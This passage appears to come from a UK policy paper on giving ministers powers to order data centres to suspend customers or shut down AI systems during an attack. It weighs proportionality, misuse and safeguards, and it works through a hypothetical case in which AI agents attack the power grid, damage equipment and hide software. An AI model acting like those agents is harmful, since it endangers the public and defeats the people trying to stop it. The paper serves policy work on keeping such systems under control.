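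Data centres often have many customers, so shutting one down to stop an attack could do much more harm than suspending only the suspected customers. Suppose that a hypothetical data centre has 2,000 customers, and that the NCSC has narrowed the source of an attack down to ten of them. If the cloud company suspends all ten for an hour, nine innocent customers lose service. If the owner shuts the whole building for that hour, 1,999 do, and a hospital may be among them. A law should therefore require ministers to choose the narrowest order that would stop the attack.

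Data centres could also keep a list of customers that run essential services and tell the government which of them can switch to another site. A minister could then see in minutes, for example, that closing a particular building would cut off two hospitals, one of which has a backup. The list would also be useful after a fire or flood.

In some cases a shutdown could do more harm than the attack. If agents had cut off 400,000 homes and could do nothing further, closing the data centre would not bring the power back, because engineers would still have to visit the substations. The order is justified only if the agents are still causing damage or preventing repairs. Before deciding, the secretary of state should therefore ask the distributors what the agents are doing now.

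### Misuse of the power

Ministers sometimes use emergency laws for purposes that Parliament barely considered when it passed them. In October 2008, as Iceland's banks collapsed, the Treasury used the 2001 anti-terrorism Act to freeze the British assets of one of them, Landsbanki, although nobody accused the bank of terrorism. The Act allowed this because it also covered threats to the British economy, and ministers could argue that they were protecting savers. Icelanders were outraged that an ally had used an anti-terrorism law against them.

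A future government could stretch an AI power in a similar way. Under Sobel's clause, the AI system need only have "contributed to" the compromise. A popular chatbot might qualify even if criminals had used it only to polish an email, and a minister could then order its shutdown. Millions of people would lose a service they use, and the attack would continue. Such an order is unlikely, because the government would look foolish and a court might intervene, but the law should rule it out.

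The clause also has weaker safeguards in some respects than the emergency law ministers already have. A shutdown order would have no expiry date, and Parliament would receive a report but would not have to approve the order, whereas it must approve emergency regulations. Unlike the Bill's existing power of direction, the clause does not require a minister to consider an order necessary and proportionate.

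Parliament could limit the power's dangers without making it too slow to use. For example, an order could expire after 24 hours unless the secretary of state renewed it, and a senior judge could review any renewal. Ministers would have to show that the AI system was a main cause of the harm and that no milder measure would work. They would also compensate innocent customers. This would encourage companies to comply quickly, because data centre managers would have less reason to argue if they expected the government to cover their customers' losses.

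Peers have already pressed for similar protections elsewhere in the Bill. Lord Clement-Jones proposed, on the Lords Constitution Committee's recommendation, that companies have the right to appeal to a tribunal if ministers penalise them for disobeying a direction. The tribunal would decide for itself whether the penalty was right, while judicial review mostly tests whether ministers acted lawfully.

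Someone other than a minister might also misuse a shutdown mechanism. In the June debate, the chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy recalled the alarm in Norway and Denmark over hundreds of buses imported from China, which someone might have been able to disable remotely. If the government could turn off British data centres remotely, hostile states would try hard to steal the controls. The clause would require only equipment and a secure channel, not remote control. Ministers should continue to avoid remote control by having a person at the company check and carry out each order.

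### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a new power can argue that Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act is enough, provided officials draft the regulations now. A new law might save two or three hours, which would matter in a fast attack, but it would not give ministers an entirely new power.

However, ministers cannot use Part 2 in ordinary times to make companies prepare, for example by requiring a data centre to install equipment, test a phone line or find out how to suspend one customer. The best case for new legislation is that it could impose these duties. Preparation would help even when a company is willing to cooperate, as most probably would be, whereas a power to compel matters only when a company refuses.

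Ministers may soon be able to impose such duties without Sobel's clause. The clause would extend section 29 of the Bill, which will let ministers make regulations about the security and resilience of important systems. Requiring a data centre to have an emergency contact and join an annual exercise seems to fit that purpose, although government lawyers would need to check. If they agreed, the government could address much of the case for early legislation while refusing a kill switch.

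Small changes to the Bill could extend ministers' powers further. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the Bill regulates, to find out whether the government thought these already included AI models and agents. That change would make many developers regulated companies, so ministers could direct them on national security grounds without first naming them in regulations as essential suppliers. The government proposed letting the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior Cabinet Office minister, give directions under the Bill, as a secretary of state can. This would give AISI's department a power it lacks under Part 2.

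With those changes, the main remaining gap would be a clear power to order a UK data centre to stop serving a customer who is attacking others, even when the data centre itself is working normally. Parliament could create this power in a sentence or two. Ministers would find it easier to defend than a kill switch, and it would probably be more useful.

### What the powers would add in the worked scenario

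In variant (a), where the model runs on a US developer's servers, Sobel's clause would do nothing to stop the attack. The Centre's proposals would help more, because ministers could order the developer's London office to search for accounts connected to the attacks. The company might well agree without an order, but an order might save an hour or two, mostly because the company's lawyers would approve the search faster if British law required it. American privacy law could still prevent the company from handing over what the customer had typed. Ministers would still depend on the developer or the US government to switch off the agents.

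A new power would make the most difference in variant (b). Suppose that by 10:00 the NCSC has traced the agents to a UK data centre. If the regulations were in force and the cloud company had rehearsed, the energy secretary could give the order over the secure channel and the company could suspend the customer by about 10:15. If ministers had only emergency regulations, already drafted, the suspension might come at around 12:30. If nobody had drafted them, it would probably take days unless the company acted voluntarily. Sobel's clause, as worded, would apply only if the model had many other users. If it were the attacker's private copy, ministers would have to fall back on emergency regulations.

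Each extra hour inside the networks gives the agents time to damage equipment and hide software that someone will later have to find. Suspending the customer would not itself restore power, but doing so two hours earlier on Monday could shorten the recovery by much more than two hours.

In variant (c), the proposed powers would add little. If some of the open-weight copies were in large British data centres, a corrected version of Sobel's clause would let ministers have those copies switched off. The Centre could use its information power to make the model's original developer share what it knows about the model's weaknesses, which might help the NCSC recognise the agents' behaviour on a network. But many of the best open-weight models come from China, where a British order would have no force.
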